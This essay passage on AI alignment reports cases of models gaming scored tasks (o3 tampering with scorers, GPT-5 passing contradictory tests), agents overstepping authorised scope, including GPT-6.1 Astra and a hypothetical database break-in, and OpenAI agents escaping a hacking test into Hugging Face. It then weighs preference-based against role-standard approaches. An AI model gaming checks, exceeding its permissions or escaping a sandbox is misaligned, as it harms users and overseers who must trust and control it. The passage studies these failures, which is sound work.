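In 2025 METR gave OpenAI's model o3 automatically scored programming tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 sometimes tampered with the scoring instead, for example by finding the answer the scoring program had already computed and returning it. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this matched what the user intended, it answered no every time.

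*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made the conflict unavoidable by using coding tests that contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Developers had rewarded these models during training for passing tests, and the models did what had been rewarded, so neither result shows that they had secret aims. But this is a small example of what Soares described in 2015, because a model that could state the user's intention acted on something else.

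Schneier and Raghavan want to measure this kind of failure in agents, which are models that can use browsers, files and bank accounts. Their proposed score covers two faults. An agent may misread the request, for example by buying a coffee plantation when its user wants a cup of coffee. Or it may do what its user asked but cause harm along the way, as when it breaks into an airline's database to get its user onto a full flight. The second agent understands what its user wants but uses means the user would never have allowed.

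The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. Fable opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local server to collect measurements. It found the bug and nothing went wrong, but Willison hadn't asked for most of this, and an agent that takes so much initiative needs a good sense of where to stop.

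The essay's proposed benchmark would put agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with real tools they could misuse and some tasks that can't be done honestly. It would run the same model with different amounts of freedom, judge it by its worst behaviour, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. It would also mark down agents that refuse or ask endless questions, since an agent that does nothing never oversteps. There are no results yet. One reader objects that such tests would be dangerous to run, and points to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the model repository Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off. METR's investigation concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

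In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, one of the most capable models in the world. Despite its capability, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The report leaves open whether the model misunderstood its limits or understood them and exceeded them to finish the job. Clearer instructions or a better grasp of context might fix the first problem, but a better grasp of context would not fix the second.

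These cases support Yudkowsky and Soares's narrow point that knowing isn't enough, but they also count against the old picture of a genie that follows orders even when the results are absurd, because most requests turn out roughly as users mean them to. As Vojta Kovarik noted in the debate under Barnett's post, current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and the remaining problem is to make powerful ones care robustly, including under pressure and in new situations. Reliability matters more as agents do more. If an agent oversteps in one task in 1,000 and its copies carry out a million tasks a day, they will overstep about 1,000 times a day.

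### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that satisfying a user's preferences is the wrong aim for an AI, even if it knows what they are. Knowing that someone would choose one thing over another doesn't reveal whether she would do so out of kindness, duty or fear. Some values may also have no common scale. A man deciding between his career and caring for his father may be unable, without being irrational, to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. And a theory of how to satisfy preferences consistently doesn't address whether a preference to humiliate a neighbour deserves to be satisfied.

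They propose that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its role, and that everyone the role affects should have a say in setting them. People already judge professionals this way. A good accountant doesn't move her client's money without permission, even if she is sure he would like the result. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its scope looks like a breach of this kind of standard, and people can recognise it as one without knowing the user's full preferences.

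Role standards make the task smaller, because an AI tutor doesn't have to infer everything a pupil values. But it still has to infer intentions, such as whether the pupil wants a hint or is about to give up. The groups who are supposed to agree on the standards may not. And somebody still has to make the AI follow the standards, which is the same problem of motivation that Soares raised about goals.

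People may not yet have preferences or standards for situations that nobody has faced. Sotala gives the example of land ownership, which people had to redefine after the aeroplane was invented. Before then, hardly anyone had needed to decide whether a farmer could forbid people to fly high above his fields. A model trained on everything written up to 1900 could have described landowners' views in detail without finding the answer, because no answer existed yet.

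An AI that tried to work out the answer itself might extend people's values in a direction they wouldn't take. Sotala discusses a suggestion that concern for animals grows slowly partly because people enjoy eating meat. An AI, which doesn't eat, could start from the same moral ideas and soon conclude that a cow's life matters as much as a person's. It might be right, but it wouldn't have discovered what people already value. It could ask them, but people who have never considered a question often take their answer from whoever explains it to them, which here would be the AI.
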